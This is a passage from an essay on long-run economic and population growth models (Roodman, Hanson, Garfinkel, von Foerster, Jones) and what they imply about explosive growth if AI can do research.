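Cotra's threshold for transformative AI (TAI) amounts to the world economy more than doubling within four years. The post estimates that this first happens between about 2037 and 2040 on Roodman's median path. But it advises against using the model to predict when such AI will arrive, because forecasts that consider AI directly use more of the relevant evidence. According to the post, the model is better suited to answering people who say that such fast growth would break with all historical trends.

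### An earlier estimate from physics

The geophysicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) had reached a similar date with a different method. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, they fitted accelerating curves to world population since year 0 and to stock market indices. A simple curve for population put the singularity in 2078. They then added waves around the curve, each about 2.8 times shorter than the one before, because physicists see such waves in materials that are about to break. The best fit with waves gave 2056, although a second solution gave 2079.

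To see how stable the result was, they fitted eight versions of the population data, adding one recent figure or dropping up to three from either end. From seven of these, they estimated a date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a different result. The 10-year margin therefore shows how much the date moves when a few data points change, not how likely the whole approach is to be wrong. The curve with waves also has seven adjustable numbers, which is a lot for a short series.

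For world output, Johansen and Sornette tried dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating one, and found that the curve matched the data satisfactorily with each. For the Dow Jones index of American shares since 1790, they used a more elaborate curve and kept only the fits whose values resembled those they had found before stock market crashes. The best fit put the date at 2053 and implied that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

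The dates 2052 and 2047 are close, but that only weakly supports either one. Both methods use formulas that must end in a singularity if growth accelerates, and long-run series for population and output share many sources. Johansen and Sornette also took their date from population. Roodman's method, applied to population with twenty more years of data, gives 2175.

They did not expect an infinite population. They wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and that friction and limited size keep real systems from reaching infinite values. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and took this as a sign that the transition had begun. This is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because both faster and slower growth would count as evidence for it.

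### Explosion or collapse

Like Ord, Roodman points out that output can't become infinite, because inventions take time to develop and adopt. These delays don't rule out very large output, however, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another great acceleration.

Roodman also argues more generally, from economic theory, that steady growth is almost impossible when people can invest output in technology and population, as they do in reality. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow built in the 1950s, investment adds only to machines and buildings. Technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model, and those rates keep the whole economy growing steadily. Without them, the economy in Roodman's model either dwindles or explodes under broadly plausible assumptions, even if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

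He illustrates this with two simulated economies that start with the same population. In one, technology, capital and skills all start at 0.03117 units, and the economy stagnates for a long time before exploding around 1800. In the other, they start at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, and the economy never takes off.

In these simulations, natural resources are fixed, which slows growth but doesn't prevent the explosion. Roodman then ran a version in which resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year while production uses them up. Production is small at first, so resources accumulate and the explosion comes about a thousand years sooner. But as output soars, it consumes resources much faster than they can recover, so they run out almost at once and output falls to zero.

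The people in this simulation never change their behaviour as the shortage gets worse, whether by switching to another fuel, protecting what is left or investing less. This is one reason Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. He uses it to show that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting endless growth. He takes the impossible dates as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could move sharply in either direction.

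Acceleration and collapse don't have the same support, though. The acceleration comes from an equation fitted to twelve thousand years of estimates, while the collapse comes from a simulation in which Roodman chose the rate of resource depletion himself. The fitted equation implies practically no chance of a collapse from today's level, but it leaves out resources, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is.

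## Or did growth rise in a few separate jumps, and can the data tell?

Roodman's curve underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it after 1960. It would make both errors if growth had jumped to a higher rate and then stayed there. The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a history of this kind. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), world product grows at a roughly constant percentage rate for a very long time, switches to a much faster constant rate, and later switches again. Hanson calls each period of roughly constant growth a growth mode.

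### Three modes in two million years

Hanson used De Long's world product series but replaced the figures before 10,000 BC, which came from a single 1960 article. His series starts with about 10,000 people two million years ago, a figure based on genetic evidence.

He first described the series as a sum of several quantities, each growing exponentially. The slowest-growing one is the largest at first, so it largely determines how fast the total grows. A faster one starts out tiny but eventually overtakes it. With four quantities, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best single hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The sum had an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable numbers (a size and a doubling time for each quantity), while a hyperbola needs only two or three.

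One of the four quantities doubled every 58 years and was the largest only from 1730 to 1903. Hanson could not say what it stood for. He suspected that the fit needed it only because a plain sum switches too abruptly to match the gradual Industrial Revolution. He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode, x, with a new one, y:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by xᵃ and yᵃ. If a is 1, the formula simply adds the two modes. If a is larger, the economy switches faster, which suits a new mode that displaces the old one, as farmers displaced foragers from the land. If a is close to zero, the switch is very slow, which suits modes that complement each other, as when factories make farm tools and better farming frees workers for factories. With this formula, three modes fitted slightly better than four modes added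 together, with the same number of adjustable parameters.

The table gives the three modes from Hanson's May 2000 draft. The last two columns are calculated from his figures. Growth due to each mode means the increase beyond what the earlier modes alone would have produced.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Growth due to the mode | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
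| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 590-fold so far | 144 times |

Industry's date looks odd because Hanson's fit gives it an *a* of only 0.094. At that value, industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths, and it was halfway through that rise in 2020. Farming had an *a* of 2.4, and its weight took about 2,400 years to rise by the same amount, which is less than three of farming's doubling times.

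Hanson's model implies that the world economy will grow by almost 6% in 2026, nearly twice the International Monetary Fund's forecast. De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods would close only about 0.7 percentage points of the gap. The model therefore also overestimates recent growth, though by less than Roodman's.

The growth rate may not be constant within a mode either. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) presents strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to make it) rises by equal amounts instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% in fifty years. A mode that worked like this would start fast and gradually slow down.

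Hanson thinks most inventions leave the growth rate alone, because a fast-growing industry slows once the size of the whole economy limits it. Very rarely, a fast-growing activity changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match it. He looked for activities that grew at the industrial pace before the whole economy did, and found scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that networks of specialists set the industrial mode apart.

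Roodman objects that the sum of exponentials, taken literally, means every economic revolution was present from the start. In Hanson's four-part version, the industrial part doubles every 15 years, so tracing it back from 1903 gives an output of about one dollar a year in the early fourteenth century. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology, but his formula doesn't include such a threshold.

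### Projecting the next jump

To estimate how fast a fourth mode would grow, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by 246, the speed-up from hunting to farming, gives 1.3 weeks. Dividing by 144, the speed-up from farming to industry, gives 2.3 weeks. He also used the speed-up from animal brain growth to hunting, which gives 2.1 weeks. The maximum size of animal brains had doubled about every 34 million years. The final paper's abstract gives a similar estimate, saying that the results weakly suggest a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

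Dating the next mode also requires an assumption about how long a mode lasts. If industry had ended after adding as many doublings to world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson then counted how many times each mode itself doubled while it was the larger part of the economy. Farming doubled about 7.6 times and hunting about 8.9 times, which at 6.3 years per doubling from 2020 gives dates of about 2067 and 2075. Sixteen doublings, as for animal brains, give 2120.

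Hanson checked the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. A similar error would shift the predicted date of the next jump by forty years. Hanson concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his dates.

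The growth rates are uncertain as well, because the forecast is based on only two transitions. The growth of brains provides a third, but Hanson acknowledges that growth in brain size isn't obviously growth in world product. The hunting rate depends largely on three population estimates: 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC.

Even the number of transitions depends on the formula. The sum of four exponentials splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps, which sped up growth about 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next jump resembles one of those, the economy will then double every year or every four years. Two formulas that fit the past almost equally well therefore give doubling times from under two weeks to four years. Hanson's first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a range of one month to four years.

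### Growth before the Industrial Revolution

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but doubts that it had been speeding up for thousands of years before. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020), he fitted this equation to population estimates that start in 10,000 BC:

population growth rate = a × populationᵇ

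Garfinkel's b, like Roodman's B, indicates hyperbolic growth when it is above 0. Using data up to 1700, Garfinkel got a range for b of about −0.2 to 0.5, so he couldn't rule out a constant growth rate. The estimate became clearly positive only when he included data up to about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, b was positive with earlier cutoff dates, but mainly because of a single data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC.

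In Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.004% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BC, 0.07% between 5000 BC and AD 1, and 0.06% between AD 1 and 1500. Nearly all the acceleration came between the first two periods, when farming was spreading. A smooth curve from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 425 million in 1500, using Roodman's B for population, gives about 75 million in AD 1, well below the usual estimate of 170 million.

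Garfinkel also points out that a single jump in the growth rate would give a positive b. If population had been constant until 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2% a year, an analysis of the whole period would still find that larger populations grew faster. Kremer's result for the full record therefore can't show whether growth accelerated gradually.

Garfinkel leans towards seeing the Industrial Revolution as a single change with its own causes. Growth in earlier centuries seems to have had different sources. As he reads Chinese economic history, much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, drained marshes, terraced hills and wider markets, and much less came from new machines. On some estimates, Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840 even as the population surged, so a growing population is not always a sign of advancing technology.

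As an example of a single change, Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen. In Allen's account, trade raised English wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made it worth inventing labour-saving machines. Profits from these machines then encouraged more research. Modern countries also show that growth can surge without a larger population. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, mainly because of its institutions.

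Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial economies weakens the case for a jump. If energy, transport, education, finance, politics, attitudes and science all affect growth, it would jump only if they changed together, and would otherwise rise gradually. Garfinkel answered that they do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, and that some of them probably caused others, as in Allen's account. He admits accounts of this kind are never fully satisfying.

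### The argument with Roodman

Roodman's first complaint was that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. But a lower B, such as Roodman's 0.55, still leads to infinite output, so evidence against a B of 1 doesn't count against Roodman's curve. Garfinkel agreed that the more important question was whether B is above 0, and said that switching between the two definitions had made his document confusing in places.

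His population results do bear on that question, because the range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes zero, which corresponds to constant growth, and stops just short of Roodman's figure. The early data therefore fit constant growth somewhat better than Roodman's curve, but not by enough to decide between them.

Garfinkel and Roodman also had partly different aims. Garfinkel wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Everyone agrees that growth sped up after 1750, so he looked for signs of acceleration before then. Roodman wanted to extrapolate from the past, so it would have been wasteful to discard the data from after 1750, which are the best available.

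They also disagreed about what counts as a statistical model. Roodman argued that a curve plus an unexplained error fits any data, since whatever the curve misses goes into the error, so even the Manhattan skyline would fit world population. To be testable, a model must also state how the errors behave, usually that each is independent of the others. If a curve runs too low for several centuries and then too high for several more, its shape is probably wrong. By this standard, neither Hanson nor Garfinkel had specified a proper model. Garfinkel accepted that he had never stated what result would confirm the hypothesis. He proposed an estimate of b that is not significantly below 0.5, using data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic treatment of random shocks.

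Roodman's model partly fails the same test, because its errors come in runs. He concluded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and said his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper was the archaeological evidence for this. But he thought a simple theory of such episodes was still missing, by which he meant an equation that starts from the present state of an economy and produces a jump.

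Christiano thought simplicity favoured the continuous curve, since a series of exponentials has more numbers to adjust. He found that three plain exponentials fit the post-1500 figures very badly. Garfinkel replied that a change lasting several centuries needn't look like one exponential replacing another. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised population growth in the Old World after 1500, and no growth model could have predicted that those crops existed.

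### How historians made the early figures

The disagreement is hard to settle because so much of the data is guesswork. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines the most widely used source, McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. For Burma, he and Jones cited a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward, but they gave population figures back to 400 BC.

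The most reliable method is to start from a good census and work backwards, subtracting births and adding deaths and emigrants. Wrigley and Roger Schofield did this for England, from the census of 1841 back to 1541. Most countries lack the records this method needs. Guinnane infers that McEvedy and Jones often chose a round growth rate and calculated the population from that. For 35% of countries, they assumed the same growth between AD 1 and 1000.

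The atlas makers also estimated a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If an economist uses those estimates to measure economic development, the results will partly reflect what the atlas makers already believed about it.

Their figure for AD 1 is especially important. They preferred a number 100 million below the accepted total for AD 1000 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone agreed on. The table shows how much growth rates would change if the true population in AD 1 were a third lower or 50% higher. The table's other population figures are Kremer's.

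| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 5000 BC–AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 170 million (usual estimate) | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 255 million | 0.08% | 0.03% |

Growth sped up after AD 1 if the lowest figure is right, but slowed by more than half if the highest is. Christiano concluded that errors of this size are quite plausible and leave almost no evidence about acceleration in the period. Such errors also weaken Garfinkel's result. If McEvedy and Jones assumed that population grew at a steady rate until the late Middle Ages, as Guinnane believes, then an analysis of their figures will tend to find steady growth. Garfinkel himself says that the poor quality of the data cancels out his finding.

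Estimates of early world product rest on a further inference, because De Long worked out early incomes from population growth. He assumed that each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, as it had between 1820 and the Second World War. In his series without the allowance for new goods, a society with no population growth has an income of about $340 per person. If a historian's guess at population growth is too high by 0.1 percentage points, estimated income per person is too high by about $117, roughly a third of that $340.

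Historians have improved some of the figures. According to Guinnane, Maddison revised 23% of the atlas's estimates for AD 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Estimates for North America before European contact once ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million people, and later work lowered the top of the range to 6.1 million.

Archaeologists have also built new regional population series from radiocarbon dates. They count how many dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, survive from each period, and correct for older remains being more likely to have disappeared. Garfinkel found that most of these series show a burst of growth, which researchers often attribute to intensive farming, and in many the population then levels off or falls. This fits a history of jumps better than it fits a steady curve. But people who take up farming also change what they leave behind, so Christiano doubts that the method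 can measure growth during those transitions. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that the series are useless for this question.

Genetic data are even less helpful because they measure effective population size, which depends on how many people passed on their genes and can fall while the total population rises. Hanson's figure of 10,000 people may also be an effective population size rather than a total.

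### What a forecaster can take from this

The record rules out a single constant growth rate. At the late twentieth century's rate of 1.8% a year, 4 million people would become 6 billion in about 400 years, so growth must once have been far slower. The rise in growth between 1500 and 1950 is also far too large to be an error in the data. For the thousands of years before 1500, though, the figures can't show whether growth rose gradually, jumped once with farming, or rose and fell with no clear trend. The evidence slightly favors Garfinkel's view that there was no steady acceleration over Roodman's curve, mainly because of the radiocarbon series and the slow growth after AD 1.

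This uncertainty affects what today's growth implies about AI. On Roodman's curve, growth should already be far above 3% a year, so each further year at 3% is evidence against the curve. If growth rises in jumps, we would expect it to stay at 3% until shortly before the next one. In an example of Hanson's, a new mode of growth with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it makes world growth 6% higher than it would have been (5.3% instead of 5%, say). The year before, the difference is under 0.4%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

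World growth statistics would therefore give very little warning. A forecaster who expects a jump would learn more by watching a small sector that is growing very quickly and seeing whether it can keep up that pace as it gets larger. Christiano estimates that an automated sector doubling every year or two would add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy.

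If the Industrial Revolution was a single event with its own causes, history provides much less reason to expect another acceleration. Garfinkel still thinks two past jumps make another one more likely than not, but he doesn't estimate when it would happen. Roodman thinks there is a significant chance that all the jumps are in the past.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, and he thinks most of his argument would hold even if the steady curve turned out to be wrong. He gives two reasons in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. First, Hanson's jumps also point to a dramatic acceleration this century, and second, standard growth theory implies explosive growth if machines fully automate both research and production. The second reason is much stronger, because Hanson's dates depend on so few transitions. But it comes from theory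 about what AI could do, so a forecaster who relies on it has to defend the claim about automation directly.

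## Why did growth stop accelerating in the twentieth century?

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) predicted that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and it reached infinity in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. They picked the 13th because it was von Foerster's birthday.

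Animals in a crowded place compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they increase. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different, because they can talk to one another and form "coalitions" against nature. A larger population might then survive better and grow faster. Their formula is:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is population and t is the date. Since the exponent, 0.99, is close to 1, the formula is almost exactly the hyperbola that Kremer later derived from the number of inventors. The table compares the formula's results with the actual population. The last column gives the growth rate needed to stay on the curve.

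| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth per year on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | about 1 | 0.4% |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 | 3.7% |
| Start of 2025 | 96 | about 8.2 | 53% |

According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe that population would become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to birth control. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", or population thermostat, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half. But von Foerster and his coauthors took their mathematics seriously. They defended the work vigorously when demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* calling it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End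 on November 13, 2026* (2026).

For about thirty years the formula predicted world population better than most demographers did. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-up articles including "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. According to MacEachern, population fell below the formula's prediction around 1993.

Population growth began to slow long before the total fell below the curve. It peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963 and was down to 0.9% by 2023, according to Al Bayan's report on the forecast. The curve required only about 1.6% in 1963, so population moved ahead of it. Growth dropped below the curve's rate at some point in the 1970s, but by then population was about an eighth above the curve, which took nearly twenty years to catch up. During that time, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula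 was working well, even though the growth rate it predicted was already too high.

Birchenall, who had questioned Kremer's evidence, returned to the 1960 forecast in *Science* in October 2026. He thinks the mathematics was sound but the forecasters mistook temporary demographic changes for a universal law. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his example of an observer in 200 BC who, by extending the trend since the start of farming, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

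He also warns against extrapolating decline. He jokingly dates the end of humanity to 5 May 3108 by extending Japan's natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole world, though a steady loss at that rate would still leave about two million people then. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, he applies the same caution to AI, where rapid progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

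### Fewer deaths, then fewer births

During the demographic transition, population growth rises temporarily because death rates fall before birth rates do. Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so its population grows by 0.2%. Better food, clean water and medicine then reduce deaths to 15, and growth rises to 2.5%. Later, families have fewer children, and when births fall to 17, growth returns to 0.2%, with far more people than before.

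Population growth speeds up in the middle of this sequence even though people aren't having more children. The demographer Dean Spears makes this point in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), where he says von Foerster misunderstood where population growth came from. Falling deaths can speed up growth only until there are few early deaths left to prevent. With 35 births per 1,000 people, a population can't grow by more than 3.5% a year even if nobody dies, and von Foerster's formula required faster growth than that from 1999 onward.

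Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, views the formula more favorably. He told Tiroler Tageszeitung that it fits the period from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century extraordinarily well and may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge. But he never thought it could work as a forecast. Surveys find that people almost everywhere want about two children, so in his view humanity already had the "peoplo-stat" that von Foerster asked for.

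The fall in births broke Kremer's loop, since extra output no longer led to more inventors, but this explains only part of the slowdown. If population were still growing at its 1963 rate, total output might grow about 1.4 percentage points faster. That would raise the International Monetary Fund's growth forecast for 2026 from 3.1% to about 4.5%, still only around half of what Roodman's curve requires. A shortage of inventors also can't explain why growth stopped accelerating as early as the 1960s, because fewer births in 1965 wouldn't have reduced the number of people working in laboratories until about 1990.

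### Why richer parents had smaller families

Malthus expected higher incomes to lead to more children. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, explains why the opposite happened. Their model is the basis of unified growth theory, which tries to account for long stagnation, industrialisation and small families together.

Parents in the model care about how many children they have and how much those children could earn. At first, technology changes so slowly that a child can farm as its parents did, and schooling adds little. As in Kremer's model, extra output raises the population, and a larger population invents things faster. Eventually technology changes so quickly that skills learned at home go out of date, while people with schooling can adapt. Schooling now raises earnings, so parents choose to have fewer children and educate them better.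 Those educated children speed up technology further, which makes schooling even more valuable.

In the model, parents have fewer children when they school them, because each child takes more of their time. Suppose parents spend a quarter of their time on children. They have five if each is unschooled and takes 5% of their time, but only two if each is schooled and takes 12.5%. Higher wages alone don't change these numbers once a family is safely above subsistence. Parents can afford more children, but each hour spent on a child also costs them more in lost pay, and in the model these two effects cancel out.

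France fits this account poorly, because its birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before mass schooling or much industry. Other explanations include family planning, women's education, contraception, city life and falling child mortality, all listed in ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026). City life matters because children there mainly cost money instead of helping with farm work. In many countries several of these changes came close together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The theory's main strength is that it explains why higher income first raised births and later didn't.

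It also implies that the transition may not have slowed invention immediately. People had fewer children, but countries educated more of them and sent a larger share into research. This could make up for slower population growth for several generations, but not indefinitely, because the share of people in research cannot exceed 100 percent.

### Ideas get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s. If each researcher had remained as effective, the economy's productivity should have grown 23 times as fast, but its growth didn't speed up. Bloom and his colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and found that it had fallen about 41-fold.

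The best-known case studied by Bloom and his colleagues is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, while growth stayed at about 35%. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before, a halving roughly every ten years.

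The finding that research productivity has fallen depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling a chip of 2,000 transistors adds 2,000, while doubling a chip of a billion adds a billion, so researchers in 2014 added far more transistors per person than those in 1971. If productivity rises by equal amounts, as *Is Growth Additive?* found, research productivity will fall when measured in percentages. But growth forecasts, such as 2% or 30%, are also percentages, so for forecasting it doesn't matter whether ideas are harder to find or each idea adds a smaller fraction to what people already have.

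Jones had worked out the consequence in the 1990s. If A is the level of technology and S is the number of researchers, then:

(dA/dt)/A = θ S ÷ Aᵝ

Here θ sets the scale, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if S rises exactly in step with Aᵝ. Researchers must therefore multiply β times as fast as technology grows:

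growth of technology = growth in the number of researchers ÷ β

Bloom and his colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years, for technology to grow by 1% a year. On this account, growth was steady in the twentieth century because the number of researchers rose steadily.

Much of that increase came from sources that must run out. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones broke down the growth of about 2% a year in American income per person since the 1950s. Population growth accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the rest came from more schooling, a larger share of people doing research, a larger share of people working, and better use of talent that employers once shut out. The shares of people working and doing research cannot rise above 100%.

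### When the number of researchers falls

Jones examined the case of a shrinking population in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). The table uses his equation to show how many times better technology becomes, starting from technology growth of 1% a year with β set to 3.

| Number of researchers | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | no limit |
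| Stays the same | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | no limit |
| Shrinks 0.5% a year | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.91 |

With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but ever more slowly. It approaches a ceiling if the number keeps shrinking, because the remaining researchers can make only a limited number of further discoveries. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome, in which living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero.

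The last two rows differ little over the first century, when it matters far more that the number of researchers stops growing than that it starts to fall. A shrinking country can delay the decline by training more of its people as scientists. The world can do the same, since many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to become scientists. If machines could do research, the amount of research would no longer depend only on the number of human researchers.

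Spears expects a falling population to slow economic growth and reduce innovation. Demographers interviewed for a column in the Taipei Times (2023) considered this more speculation than science. Their criticism is fair for the distant future, since no one can know birth rates centuries ahead. But there is also no strong reason to expect population to level off. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, rejects the idea that families will settle at just over two children, the number that keeps a population constant.

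### How soon will the population peak?

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) expects the population to peak as early as 2030. He fitted curves to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model. He found a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000 that would reach zero in 2030. Before about 1700, the line was much flatter and would have reached zero in 3130. In his fit, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled around 1693.

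He attributes the change to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, carbon dioxide in the air rose almost in proportion to population, by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. In his account, fuel supported a larger population, which then extracted more fuel.

The proportion can't show that fuel caused the growth, because a larger population would burn more fuel whatever had made it grow. Fossil fuels also explain how growth continued after 1850 better than why it sped up around 1700. Britain was burning a lot of coal in 1700, but most of the world was not, and the population also surged in China. In an interview with Popular Science, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen gives much of the credit to potatoes and maize from the Americas.

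After 2000, the actual figures for 1/N rise above the straight line. Yakovenko describes the bend with a formula that physicists use for two lines that approach each other but never cross:

N = C ÷ √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

C is 263 billion and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ hardly matters and the curve is almost an ordinary hyperbola. Near 2030, τ keeps the denominator above zero, so population peaks at 263 ÷ 32, or about 8.2 billion. Yakovenko suggests that growth had to stop accelerating once population was changing substantially within a human lifetime.

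The formula is symmetrical, so population must fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before. World population would drop to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of 1.1% a year, which is faster than Japan's present natural decrease. Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion already looks too low. The World Bank data he used give 8.06 billion people in 2023, and three more years of growth at 0.9% would bring that to about 8.28 billion in 2026.

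Other equations fit the same history but give different forecasts. Ta Nea's *Νέα μελέτη προειδοποιεί για πιθανή ραγδαία μείωση του παγκόσμιου πληθυσμού* (2026) describes one that Kostya Trachenko of Queen Mary University of London and a co-author adapted from the physics of glass. It covers 12,000 years of population growth, including the slowdown since 1970, and predicts neither an explosion nor a collapse if current trends continue.

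The United Nations expects a much later peak, of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). Its demographers start from the number of people of each age and estimate how many will have children, move or die. This method is more reliable than a curve for the next few decades, because most people who will become parents in the next twenty years have already been born. It is less reliable for the 2080s, when the total will depend on people whose own parents are not yet born. Yakovenko notes that the UN has been lowering its forecasts, so the peak may well come before 2084, though 2030 is very unlikely.

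If β is 3 and the share of people in research stops rising, even the UN's projected population growth of under 0.4% a year could sustain technological progress of little more than 0.1% a year.

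## What happens to these models if AI can do the work of inventors?

If computers can do research, a richer economy can buy more of them, and Kremer's loop could restart with machines in place of people. Whether growth would accelerate again depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much of the extra output goes back into research.

### Human and artificial researchers

A slightly more general version of Jones's equation covers both cases:

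dA/dt = Lᵐ Aᶠ

A is technology and L is research labour. If the exponent m is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If some of them duplicate one another's work, m is below 1. The exponent f is positive if past discoveries make the next one easier and negative if they make it harder. Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, Lᵐ ÷ A¹⁻ᶠ, so 1 − f corresponds to β in Jones's version.

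If the number of human researchers grows at a rate n, Jones's formula for steady growth becomes:

growth of technology = m n ÷ (1 − f)

Bloom and his colleagues estimate that 1 − f for the American economy is 3.1 if m is 1, and 2.4 if m is 0.75 (cited in MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). In both cases, technology grows by about 1.3% a year if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, roughly its average since 1930.

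Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that whenever technology gets 1% better, the same computers do 1% more research. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c Aᵐ⁺ᶠ

Here c is a constant. Growth accelerates only if m + f is above 1. The table works out both versions of Bloom's estimate.

| | m = 1 | m = ¾ |
|---|---|---|
| f | −2.1 | −1.4 |
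| m + f | −1.1 | −0.65 |
| Growth rate after technology doubles, fixed number of researchers | 12% of its starting value | 19% |
| Growth rate after technology doubles, AI labour in step with A | 23% of its starting value | 32% |

Both values of m + f are far below 1, so AI researchers of this kind would slow the decline in growth but not stop it. Suppose their arrival immediately raised technology's growth rate from 1.25% to 12.5% a year. With m at three-quarters, technology would double in about ten years, and by then its growth rate would have fallen to 4%.

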